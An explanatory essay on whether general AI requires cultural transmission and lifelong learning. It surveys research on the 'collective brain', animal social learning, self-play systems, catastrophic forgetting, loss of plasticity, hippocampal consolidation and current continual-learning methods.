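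Deaf people in Nicaragua provide some of the best evidence of what culture adds within a human lifetime. Most deaf Nicaraguans had no shared sign language until schools in Managua brought many of them together in the late 1970s. The first pupils developed a simple one, and younger pupils made it richer. In 2010, Jennie Pyers, Ann Senghas and colleagues asked adults from both groups to find a hidden object while disoriented. The younger group, whose signs described locations more consistently, did better, even though the older group had more life experience. The improvements other people had made to the language over a few years apparently helped individuals reason about space.

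### The collective brain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their success less to clever individuals than to a "collective brain", a population whose members learn from one another. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* compares innovations to thoughts, which don't depend on any particular nerve cell. On this account, a population innovates faster if its members are well connected, copy accurately and have varied ideas.

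People can improve a technology in this way without understanding it. In a 2019 experiment, Maxime Derex and colleagues asked chains of five people to make a wheel roll down a track faster by moving four weights along its spokes. Each person saw some of the settings the previous person had tried. The wheels got faster along each chain, but the last people in the chains understood no better than the first why some settings worked.

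A population can also lose skills. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a model in which everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment. Average skill changes as follows:

change per generation = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

- N is the number of people who learn from one another, and ln N is its natural logarithm.
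- α (alpha) is how far a typical learner falls short of the person they copy. It is larger for harder skills.
- β (beta) is how much learners' results vary.

Suppose β is 1 and a hard skill has an α of 7. In a population of 4,000, average skill rises by about 1.9 per generation, because enough people try that some surpass the person they copy. In a population of 200, it falls by about 1.1. The break-even population is roughly 620, compared with about 11 for an easy skill with an α of 3. A population that shrinks can therefore lose its hardest skills while keeping its easy ones.

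Henrich used the model to explain the archaeology of Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but no bone tools from after about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones also disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, although some of the earlier ones may have come from the stomachs of seals. Henrich concluded that isolation had left too few people to maintain the harder skills.

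### The dispute over population size

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the example. They say bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points were also easy to make, requiring only that someone break a long bone and rub the end on something rough. After giving them up, Tasmanians still made woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make.

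Critics of the model object mainly to its assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. Studies of small societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents. In simulations where people copied only their parents, or only the most common behaviour, population size made no difference to skill. People could also make up for the loss of a gifted teacher by practising more.

Vaesen and colleagues reviewed the eight studies that had compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology. Only two found that larger populations had more complex tools. Four found that tool complexity was linked only to environmental risk, such as an unreliable food supply.

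Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original model already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best person only a fraction p of the time, p multiplies the whole right-hand side of the equation. Skill then changes more slowly, but the break-even population stays the same. The link between population size and skill disappears only if p is zero, and they cite evidence that people who first learn from their parents later switch to better models.

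They also point to laboratory experiments. In one from 2013, Derex and colleagues had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people build virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, and the larger groups were better at keeping the complicated net design. Henrich and colleagues say the six studies that found no effect counted the people in each group, whereas the model concerns the number who share information, including with neighbouring groups. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test because archaeologists can rarely measure who talked to whom. The reply leaves the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper.

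So Tasmania is weak evidence that isolation makes people lose technology, and the effect of population size on history remains uncertain. The two sides disagree about what makes shared knowledge grow or shrink, but both accept that individuals depend on it, and neither thinks a Tasmanian canoe builder worked out the design alone.

### Skills that animals learn but don't invent

Some animals can also learn from others what they apparently can't work out for themselves. In 2024, Alice Bridges, Lars Chittka and colleagues built a box that a bumblebee could open only by pushing a blue tab out of the way and then a red one, which uncovered sugar water. Colonies with access to the box for up to 24 days never learned to open it. The researchers trained some bees by temporarily rewarding the first step as well. When 15 untrained bees foraged alongside the trained ones, five learned to open the box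 without ever getting a reward for the first step.

The same year, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a machine containing peanuts. To get one, a chimpanzee had to pick up a wooden ball, hold open a drawer, put the ball inside and close the drawer. None managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and over the next three months 14 others learned the skill.

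These studies show that bees and chimpanzees, like humans, can learn things that are too hard for them to invent. In both studies, however, people had designed the solution and taught it to the first animal. No bee or chimpanzee then added another step for others to learn.

Humans keep adding to what earlier generations learned, and Pothos and Widdows attribute much of this to written language. Printing, for example, let astronomers share accurate tables of their observations, which sailors used to navigate over long distances.

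### Having the products and taking part

People who say general intelligence needs culture may mean that a mind needs the products of culture, such as language, mathematics and recorded observations. They may also mean that it must help create knowledge and pass it on. Someone who rejects both claims thinks a good enough learner could discover everything it needs from its own experience.

Language models already have many of the products of human culture, because they train on what people have written. It is harder to tell whether they also need to take part in that culture, since people normally do both. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan came unusually close to having the products alone. As a teenager in southern India, he learned much of his mathematics from a British book that listed about 5,000 results with little proof. He went on to make many original discoveries before he had much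 contact with other researchers, but he also rediscovered results that European mathematicians already knew, so taking part would have saved him time. He had still taken part in culture to some extent, because he grew up with a family, a school and a language.

Bakshi argues that access to what earlier generations produced may not be enough. His example is the law, where a model trained on court decisions has never settled a dispute or written an opinion that later judges cited, distinguished or extended. He also cites Henrich's work on populations that lost technologies when the networks for teaching them broke down, and suggests that a system that can't help pass knowledge between generations may never reach AGI.

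Those populations lost skills because skilled people died and their pupils copied them imperfectly. Developers can copy a model's weights exactly, so a model doesn't need pupils to preserve its skills. The comparison therefore gives a reason why mortal learners need to pass on their skills, but not why every general intelligence does.

Bakshi also writes that, as of early 2026, no deployed system took part in the process. That claim is now harder to defend. In May, OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, and Will Sawin then improved on the result, as mathematicians do with one another's work. But the model's weights didn't change when Sawin published. A later model could learn from his improvement if developers included it in the training data, so a succession of models can take part more fully than any single model.

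### Learning without human examples

Board games provide the clearest cases of machines that learned without the products of culture. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero began with the rules of Go and random moves, and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games out of 100 against the earlier program that had learned partly from human games and had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered opening sequences that people had developed over centuries, and later dropped some of them for its own alternatives.

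AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. After four hours of training, it played chess better than Stockfish, a program already far stronger than any person. AlphaZero shows that a player can become an expert at these games without the knowledge people have built up over many generations of study.

However, a board game comes with rules and a score. Over millions of games, AlphaZero could try any move, compute the resulting position exactly and determine who had won. To learn medicine this way, a program would need to try millions of treatments on patients, or on a simulation accurate enough to replace them. A later DeepMind program, MuZero, learned to plan without being given the rules, but it still received a score.

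Programming is a broader field in which a machine can check its own work. In 2025, Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a language model invent its own programming problems and learn from solving them. It did better on tests of coding and mathematics than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems collected by people. But it had been pretrained on human text, so it had already learned from human culture when self-play started.

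Ideas that a machine discovers alone can also enter human culture. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues extracted ideas from AlphaZero that were missing from human games, and showed positions illustrating them to four chess grandmasters. All four then got better at solving positions of the same kind.

Human history gives reason to doubt that inherited knowledge is strictly necessary, since the first people to farm or write had no earlier farmers or writers to learn from. A population can build up a culture from almost nothing, although this took humans many thousands of years and they learned from one another throughout. A single machine that kept everything it learned might do the same without passing anything on. However, nobody has built a machine that comes close to this, and every AI system with a very wide range of skills has learned from human culture. With known methods, such a range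 seems to depend on the products of culture, but the evidence that a system must also take part in culture is much weaker.

### Imitation and invention

A population that only passed on what it knew would never learn anything new. *Not by transmission alone* explains that cultural evolution needs invention to supply new behaviours, and transmission and selection to spread them. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, argues that language models are good at transmission but poor at invention.

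Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik tested this in 2023 with problems such as drawing a circle without a compass. Participants could choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but a ruler is no help in drawing a circle, whereas they could trace around the teapot. The researchers tested 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. They also asked a question that required only knowing which objects usually go together.

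The children answered that easier question correctly about 88% of the time, and GPT-4, the best model, about 83%. On the problems that needed a new use for an object, children chose correctly about 85% of the time and adults about 95%. GPT-4 got about 76%, and the weakest model less than 10%.

Those results fit Gopnik's view, but the gap between children and the best model was only about nine percentage points. The comparison also wasn't perfectly equal, because the children watched animations while the models read descriptions. The models are now several generations old, and the task required very little invention, since it only involved choosing one of three objects.

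Henry Farrell, Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued more broadly in Science in March 2025 that large models are cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which help people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know without being intelligent itself. They think it is a mistake to see large models mainly as intelligent agents.

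An incident later that year fitted their description well. In October 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems listed as open. The solutions had already been published, but Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the list, hadn't known about them. GPT-5's search was useful, but it didn't produce new mathematical results.

The unit-distance proof is harder to describe as transmission, and so are two other results that people or computers can check:

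- In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's method from 1969 takes 49. Anyone can check the new method by working through the algebra.
- In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, produced a proof for Erdős problem 728. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, although people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question Erdős meant to ask.

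These checks show that the results are correct, but not how much they draw on ideas in the training text. A model's new proof may combine existing methods, but most human proofs do too, so this is a poor reason to deny that the model has invented something. AlphaEvolve also relied on a separate program, which tested each of the language model's proposals and kept the ones that scored best.

The claim that language models can only pass on what people already know therefore no longer holds in mathematics. Farrell and colleagues could still be right that the models' main effect on society will be to reorganise human knowledge, since a technology can do that and also produce something new. Models may also be much worse at inventing things when nobody can check the answer quickly, as in designing a school or writing a constitution.

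### Knowledge passed between AI agents

If AI agents could build on one another's discoveries for many generations, they might develop a culture of their own. In 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested whether cooperation evolves in this way. Each generation had 12 language-model agents, which played a game where they could give resources to one another. The recipient got twice as much as the donor gave up. All the agents would do well if everyone gave generously, but each had a reason to keep everything. Donors could see some of the recipient's past behavior.

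After each generation, the richest half of the agents survived. New agents replaced the rest, read advice from the survivors, and wrote their own strategies. Over ten generations, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more and became richer. Agents based on Gemini 1.5 did not improve reliably, and those based on GPT-4o became less generous.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) explains that Vallinder and Hughes's experiment couldn't rule out that new agents tended to rewrite strategies in a particular direction, regardless of which agents had survived. If Claude made each strategy it wrote a little kinder, cooperation would rise without any selection of better strategies. The market study adds a neutral condition to separate this effect from selection. Even if selection was responsible, Vallinder and Hughes's agents passed on a habit of giving, which is different from accumulating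 skills that earlier agents lacked.

*GlossoGen* (2026) comes closer to testing that. Groups of agents developed different new languages, and some of these languages could be passed on to new agents. Some of the new agents could not have constructed such a language alone, like the bees that learned to open a box they couldn't work out for themselves. The study concludes that current models have the necessary ingredients for a culture that accumulates. It doesn't claim that the agents already have such a culture, which would require later generations to keep making improvements.

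*TerraLingua* (2026) does report accumulation among agents in a simulated world. The agents made objects that others could reuse, built long lineages of creations from earlier ones, wrote down norms and formed institutions. But this happened only with the right combination of environmental pressure, limits on the agents' abilities and shared objects. Otherwise their societies collapsed or stopped developing, and greater intelligence or creativity alone didn't prevent this. An agent that can keep everything it needs has less reason to leave something for the next one, so the need for limits fits Griffiths's suggestion that human culture is partly a response to short lives and slow communication.

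An informative experiment would compare ten generations of agents with a single agent that had the same total computing time and could keep notes throughout. If the later generations solved problems that the single agent couldn't, passing knowledge on would have contributed something that more computing time did not. If the single agent did equally well, a machine might be able to use its own records in place of the knowledge that people inherit from earlier generations.

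## Learning that continues through life

Someone who starts a job at 25 is usually far better at it by 35 and can still ride a bicycle if they learned as a child. Artificial neural networks have trouble both keeping old skills and continuing to learn. Training on new material can cause catastrophic forgetting of what a network already knows. A network that trains for long enough on changing material can also lose much of its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Developers avoid both problems by freezing a model's weights before release. Researchers disagree about whether a frozen model with a long context window and good notes could be generally intelligent.

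### How a network forgets

Forgetting happens because the same weights serve more than one task. Imagine a tiny network that decides how to write the date in a memo. Its first input, x₁, is 1 for every memo. Its second input, x₂, is 1 if the client is in London and 0 if the client is in New York. The network calculates:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The network puts the day first if its output is positive and the month first if its output is negative. Both weights start at zero. Developers train the network on London memos until the output is +1, then on New York memos alone until the output is −1.

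| | w₁ | w₂ | London output (should be +1) | New York output (should be −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After London memos | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| After New York memos | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| After training on both, mixed together | −1 | 2 | +1 | −1 |

A London memo uses both weights, so the first round of training raises both to 0.5. A New York memo uses only w₁, so the second round lowers w₁ to −1 and leaves w₂ at 0.5. London memos also depend on w₁, so the network now gets them wrong. Setting w₁ to −1 and w₂ to 2 would satisfy both rules, but training on New York memos alone doesn't produce those weights because it reduces only the error on those memos.

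*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes an early demonstration in which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network 17 sums that involve adding one, then 17 that involve adding two. Within five rounds of training on the new sums, the network's score on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. It was 1% by ten rounds and zero by 15.

People forget more gradually. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables such as "dax" with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the old pairs little by little.

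New learning may sometimes erase what an animal learned earlier. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They relearned the 40-second interval no faster than if they had never known it. Rats that had learned both intervals during the same period could switch between them quickly. One reading is that learning the intervals in sequence erased the first, much as it would in a simple artificial network.

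A network that fails a test on old material can sometimes relearn it very quickly, which suggests that it kept some of what it had learned. Sharing weights across tasks causes forgetting, so engineers can reduce it by making each task use different units. But shared weights also let a network generalise. A network that kept London and New York entirely separate couldn't apply what it learned about one city's memos to the other's.

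### Networks that stop learning

Loss of plasticity is a different failure, in which a network may do badly on new material even if it doesn't need to remember the old. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested for it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They paired its 1,000 categories to make a long series of small tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, they trained a network on 1,200 pictures, tested it on 200 others, and carried most of its weights over to the next task. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score meant the network was getting worse at learning.

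The networks classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network (one with no hidden layers), and some did worse. An earlier version of the paper reports one such drop, from 89% to 77%.

In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network to recognise 5 categories of object, then 10, and so on up to 100. They kept training it on the old categories so that forgetting would not affect the result. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. After 40 categories its earlier training began to become a handicap, and by the end it was 5% less accurate than the network trained from scratch.

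The failure was worse in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk on a floor whose slipperiness changed every 2 million steps. The standard algorithm did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even when the floor stayed the same, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the robot was failing every attempt.

Inside these networks, many units had stopped responding to almost anything, and others had become near-copies of one another. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, gives a few of the least useful units a fresh start during training. It scores each unit as follows:

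usefulness = running average of [size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights]

A unit scores low if it rarely responds or has little effect on the next layer. The algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the change doesn't disturb what the network already does. It then protects the new unit for a while, since a unit with no outgoing weights would otherwise be replaced next. In a layer of 512 units, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates. This was enough to eliminate the loss in the 100-category experiment, and the robot kept improving on the unchanging floor.

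The result shows that neural networks don't have to lose plasticity. Simpler methods that keep the weights small also worked on some of the tasks. However, *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) found that several remedies from other settings failed in on-policy learning, while methods that renew parts of the network worked consistently. Dohare and colleagues used small networks because a systematic study of large language models would have cost too much, so their work doesn't show how soon a frontier model would lose plasticity.

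### How brains may avoid forgetting

The best-known explanation of how brains avoid forgetting is that they learn at two speeds. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that the hippocampus stores a new experience immediately, using connections that don't carry most long-term knowledge. It later reactivates the memory many times, slightly changing the connections in the neocortex each time. The neocortex therefore learns the new experience mixed with many others, as the network in the memo example does when it trains on both cities together.

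In one of their simulations, a network already trained on various birds and fish had to learn about penguins, which are birds that swim and can't fly. Training it on penguins alone damaged what it had learned about other animals. Mixing penguins with the other examples took longer but did little damage.

Evidence from brain injuries fits this account. People with damage to the hippocampus often lose memories from the period before the injury but keep older ones, and in severe cases the affected period stretches back 15 years or more. In animal experiments, researchers trained rats to fear a place by giving them shocks there, then damaged the hippocampus after different delays. Rats with damage within a day of learning showed no sign of remembering the place, while those with damage weeks later remembered it much better, although more time had passed. Where or how the brain stored the memory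 had changed in the meantime. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that recent memories just have more fading left to do.

The reactivation seems to happen partly during sleep. *Biological underpinnings for lifelong learning machines* (Kudithipudi, Aguilar-Simon and colleagues, 2022) describes recordings in which a rodent's place cells fire in the same order as on an earlier run, but much faster. According to R&D World, Dharshan Kumaran of DeepMind said this theory inspired part of the system that learned to play Space Invaders and other video games. The system stored recent play in a memory buffer and replayed it in mixed order.

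Brains probably protect old knowledge in other ways too. Kudithipudi and colleagues describe synapses that become easier or harder to change depending on their history, so a stray signal leaves only a temporary trace, while a repeated signal leaves a lasting one.

A more recent proposal puts the protection inside each nerve cell. A cell receives most of its input through branches called dendrites. SyNergy's *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026) summarises a computer model by Sebastian Onasch, Julijana Gjorgjieva and colleagues. In the model, inhibitory cells block learning on some of a cell's branches and allow it on others, depending on the context. A cell can then take part in several memories through different branches, and forming a new memory doesn't change the connections on the blocked branches. The model network could still recall a whole memory from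 part of it. Experiments have not yet confirmed that brains do this, according to The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026).

Some evidence from mice is consistent with it. Infobae's *El hallazgo que cambia la forma de entender cómo las neuronas almacenan* (2026) describes a study by Attila Losonczy and colleagues, who recorded from place cells while mice looked for water in virtual reality. When the researchers moved the reward within a familiar environment, the cell bodies adjusted immediately, but some of their dendrites kept the old pattern. NYU Langone Health's *Newfound 'Switchboard' Helps the Brain Form New Memories Without Forgetting Older Ones* (2026) reports another way for the same cells to carry different information. In six mice, about a quarter of the cells in one part of the hippocampus carried both incoming and outgoing signals, but fired in different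 combinations for each. Neither study tested whether blocking the mechanism causes forgetting.

A language model has rough counterparts to the two speeds of learning. Its context window and notes take in new material immediately, and its weights hold general knowledge acquired slowly. It lacks the brain's nightly transfer from the fast system to the slow one. Engineers could add that transfer without copying dendrites or a hippocampus, so brain research supports requiring the function more strongly than it supports requiring the biological form. The dispute is about whether a general system needs the transfer at all.

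### The case for returning to the weights

Dwarkesh Patel thinks general AI capability requires learning that continues through life. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), he observes that AI has improved much more slowly at using websites than at programming, even though it is easy to check whether an AI system has ordered the right item from a website. His explanation is that developers can give a thousand copies of an agent the same piece of software and let each try to add the same feature, but they can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout because Amazon would block them.

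Developers can build imitation websites for AI systems to practise on, and Patel expects them to solve this problem soon. But nobody can simulate a court case, an election or a young company accurately enough for a system to practise on it thousands of times, and the real results take months or years to arrive. Patel concludes that a system can become good at such work only by learning a lot from a few real attempts, something present training methods do badly.

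Patel's second argument is that it is wasteful for models not to learn from use. He estimates that 30–50% of an AI company's computing power goes to running models for users. Those users show the model what real organisations need and where it goes wrong, but the model retains none of this. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who gets more and more case studies but has never done an internship.

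Patel doesn't think a longer context window would fix this. A model stores keys and values for every token in its window, so the store grows with everything the model reads. In Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion weights, each token takes up about a third of a megabyte. A million tokens would need about 330 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the weights. Newer designs are more compact, but the store still grows. Patel argues that people have no such growing store because they compress what they learn, which also helps them see general rules.

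Compression probably helps, as the experiments on how much models memorise suggested. But Patel's argument about waste doesn't require a model that learns continuously. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, said in September 2025 that it used data on which suggestions users accepted to retrain the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, and released new versions within hours. Users accepted the new model's suggestions 28% more often. Unlike Patel's hard cases, this task is narrow and its success is quick and easy to measure. Still, the example shows that a developer can add lessons from use to a model's weights by retraining it frequently.

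David Silver and Rich Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a system trained on text written by people can learn from it only what people already know. They want agents that learn from one long stream of experience, with rewards that come from the world. For example, a health assistant could learn from whether its user sleeps better over several months rather than whether a person liked the advice.

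In October 2026, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed explained the plans of their new company, Oak Lab, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton objects to the phrase "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual. He and Javed also appeal to the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent knows is an approximation that it has to keep revising as its circumstances change.

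This is a good argument that a general system needs to keep adjusting, but it doesn't show that the system has to do so by changing its weights. An assistant that reads this week's prices from a file has also revised its approximation. The argument is stronger for things that are hard to write down, such as how a particular customer tends to react to bad news.

Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 paper he co-authored doesn't establish this. Its experiments showed that a network could keep learning, but the researchers deliberately kept forgetting from affecting the 100-category test. Renewing only the least useful units should do little harm to old knowledge, but ordinary training continues and can still overwrite what the other units have learned. In October, Oak Lab was still working towards its target of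 a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts.

### The case for context and notes

The opposing view, which Patel describes but rejects, is that a frozen model can learn whatever it needs inside its context window. Training is expensive, but a developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. On this view, the speed at which the model learns within a session is what matters, and it has been improving. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, a developer could fit six months of experience into the window.

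By a rough estimate, an employee who reads and hears 20,000 words each working day takes in about 2.5 million words in six months. At one and a half tokens per word, that is 3.75 million tokens, or roughly two to four times the size of the longest context windows that several companies now offer. Video would take far more tokens, but for office work that consists mostly of text, context length is no longer the main obstacle.

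A model with frozen weights can also do something very close to learning. In 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues worked out weights for a single attention layer that make it do the same calculation as one step of gradient descent, the usual training method, on examples in the context window. Their proof applies to a simple kind of network and a simple task, fitting a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, but it shows that a network can learn something while its weights stay fixed.

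Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 gives a more practical example. Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, and almost no text in it is online. Researchers gave the model a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. The model translated between English and Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that most of the benefit in this kind of test comes from the translated sentences, and very little from the explanations of grammar. The Kalamang result therefore doesn't disprove Steven Byrnes's prediction that a frozen model can't build up a whole new field of concepts from a textbook.

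The best evidence that frozen models can do long pieces of work comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. By May, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) also gave 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had frozen weights like the other two models.

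METR gives several warnings about these figures. It has too few long tasks to measure reliably beyond 16 hours, so nobody knows how far the model's horizon extends past that. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The 16 hours is the time a person would need, not the time the model spent working, and a 50% success rate would be poor for most employees.

A more important limitation for continual learning is that the people METR times are usually new to the task, like the model. In a small comparison from 2025, METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a software project as its own maintainers, who had spent years learning how it worked. A 16-hour horizon therefore shows that a frozen model can often match two days' work by a capable newcomer, but not that it could learn a project over years as the maintainers did.

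Long context windows also don't guarantee that a model uses everything in them. In a 2025 test called NoLiMa, models had to find a relevant sentence that shared almost no words with the question. GPT-4o got 99.3% right with short texts and 69.7% when the text was 32,000 tokens long. Newer models are better at this, but the problem would be much harder with millions of tokens of work history. Patel also recalls Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, telling him that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when run on long ones. Patel takes this as a sign that skills learned on short tasks don't automatically extend to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

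chrhenning, in *Continual Learning*, separates two abilities that this debate often runs together. A household robot that records which plants it watered last week has stored something. It has learned something in the fuller sense only if the record makes it better at looking after plants, including ones it has never seen. Researchers have built networks that can write to and read from an external memory for years, and chrhenning argues that solving storage would leave the harder ability unsolved.

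The distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle whether lessons should be stored in a model's weights or in notes. A robot could write down that plants by the south window dry out sooner and then apply this to a new fern. The results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a frozen model can draw such lessons from its own record over the course of a game. There is little direct evidence on whether it can do so over months of work in one place.

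### How much experience a learner needs

Patel's argument depends on machines learning inefficiently. He estimates that models have "1/1-millionth" of human sample efficiency during training. We can roughly check this estimate for language.

1. Jill Gilkerson and colleagues had young American children wear small recorders all day. On average, the recordings contained roughly 12,000 words a day from nearby adults.
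2. Over five years, that comes to 12,000 × 365 × 5, or about 22 million words.
3. The typical model that LeCun describes trains on about 20 trillion words.
4. The model therefore gets about 900,000 times as many words as the child.

Frank's upper limit for the words a child hears gives a ratio a little over a third as large. Patel's figure is therefore somewhat high but roughly the right size, as long as it refers to words.

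The gap in word counts is much less reliable as a measure of efficiency, because a frontier model and a five-year-old don't have the same skills. The model has learned law, chemistry and dozens of languages from its 20 trillion words, but it has never done a physical task such as tying a shoelace. A fairer test would measure how much text a model needs to learn what a child knows about language. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, teams train models on at most 100 million words. The best entries have done about as well on grammar tests as some models trained on thousands of times more text. For grammar, then, the gap may be nearer to a factor of ten than a million. It is probably much larger for common sense about the physical world, which children also learn by looking and touching.

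Defenders of present methods reply that a child doesn't start from nothing. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals learn quickly mainly because evolution has already wired their brains to do so. A foal can stand within hours of birth, too soon to have learned how by trial and error. On this account, pretraining does for a model what evolution and childhood together do for a person, so comparing it with childhood alone is unfair.

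The size of the genome limits how much this reply can explain. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters, and each takes 2 bits to specify because it can be one of four. That makes less than 800 megabytes, and much of it is for other things, such as building a liver. The training text LeCun describes as typical is over 100,000 times as large. Evolution can't have stored anything like that much knowledge in the genome, but it could have stored a good way of learning, a rough plan of the brain's connections and some instincts about what to pay attention to.

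Prior structure may therefore explain most of the human advantage, but this reply gives only limited support to the view that present methods will be enough. If evolution's main contribution was a better learning procedure, machines may need one too. The reply does give a reason to compare people with models that have finished pretraining, and in that comparison the gap is much smaller. The model that learned some Kalamang used the same few hundred sentences as the human learner, and GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than most people to finish ARC-AGI-3's games. Changing the weights is still slow and inefficient, and that is the process Patel wants models to use on the job.

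### Methods and forecasts

Researchers have three main ways to reduce forgetting when they do change the weights. They can replay old material alongside the new, add capacity for the new material, or penalise changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks.

Replay works well, but keeping all past experience takes more and more storage. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to add capacity, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. *Transformer* compares LoRA to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for adjusting recipes but won't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

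The best-known penalty is elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. Leaving out a constant, training reduces the following quantity:

error on the new task + λ × [F₁(w₁ − w₁*)² + F₂(w₂ − w₂*)² + …]

Here w₁* is the first weight's value after the old task, F₁ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ (lambda) sets how strongly the penalty protects old knowledge. The method works when the old task depends little on some of the network's weights. It would fail on the memo example, because London memos depend equally on both weights. The penalty would hold w₂ at 0.5 and leave w₁ somewhere between 0.5 and −1, so training would never reach the pair of weights that works for both cities.

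Some newer methods choose more carefully which parts of a model to change. In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta gave a language model a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots that the model used far more for a new fact than for ordinary text. The model's score on older general-knowledge questions fell by 89% after ordinary training on new facts, 71% with LoRA, and 11% with their method, although it learned the new facts about equally well in each case. This is a large improvement, but the test covered isolated facts, not skills.

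In June 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT described SEAL, a system in which a model reads a passage, writes out its implications and then trains on what it wrote. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing notes that improve its later answers. The model correctly answered 47.0% of questions about the passages without seeing the text, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. But it gradually forgot earlier passages as it studied new ones.

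*An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes an even narrower change, which a model made to its own weights in November 2026. It reports that the model found an internal direction that distinguished its finished answers from those that ran out of tokens, and weakened that direction. The edit seems to have corrected a bad habit on mathematics problems, which is useful but different from learning new mathematics.

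Google has tried building networks whose parts learn at different speeds. Its Titans design, from December 2024, keeps the core model frozen and attaches a small memory network that updates its own weights when it receives surprising input. A later framework, Nested Learning, extends this to many parts that change at different rates. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* reports that Hope, a prototype based on the framework, predicted text better than a standard transformer and did well at finding details in long documents. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said the results did not solve the problem of forgetting. Each test also took only a single session, so the results don't show whether Hope could improve at a job over months.

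*Multi-Synaptic Cooperation*, a 2026 conference paper, takes another idea from biology and joins each pair of units with several connections instead of one. According to the paper, earlier methods reduce forgetting only to some extent, often need more capacity as tasks accumulate, and can be sensitive to the order of tasks.

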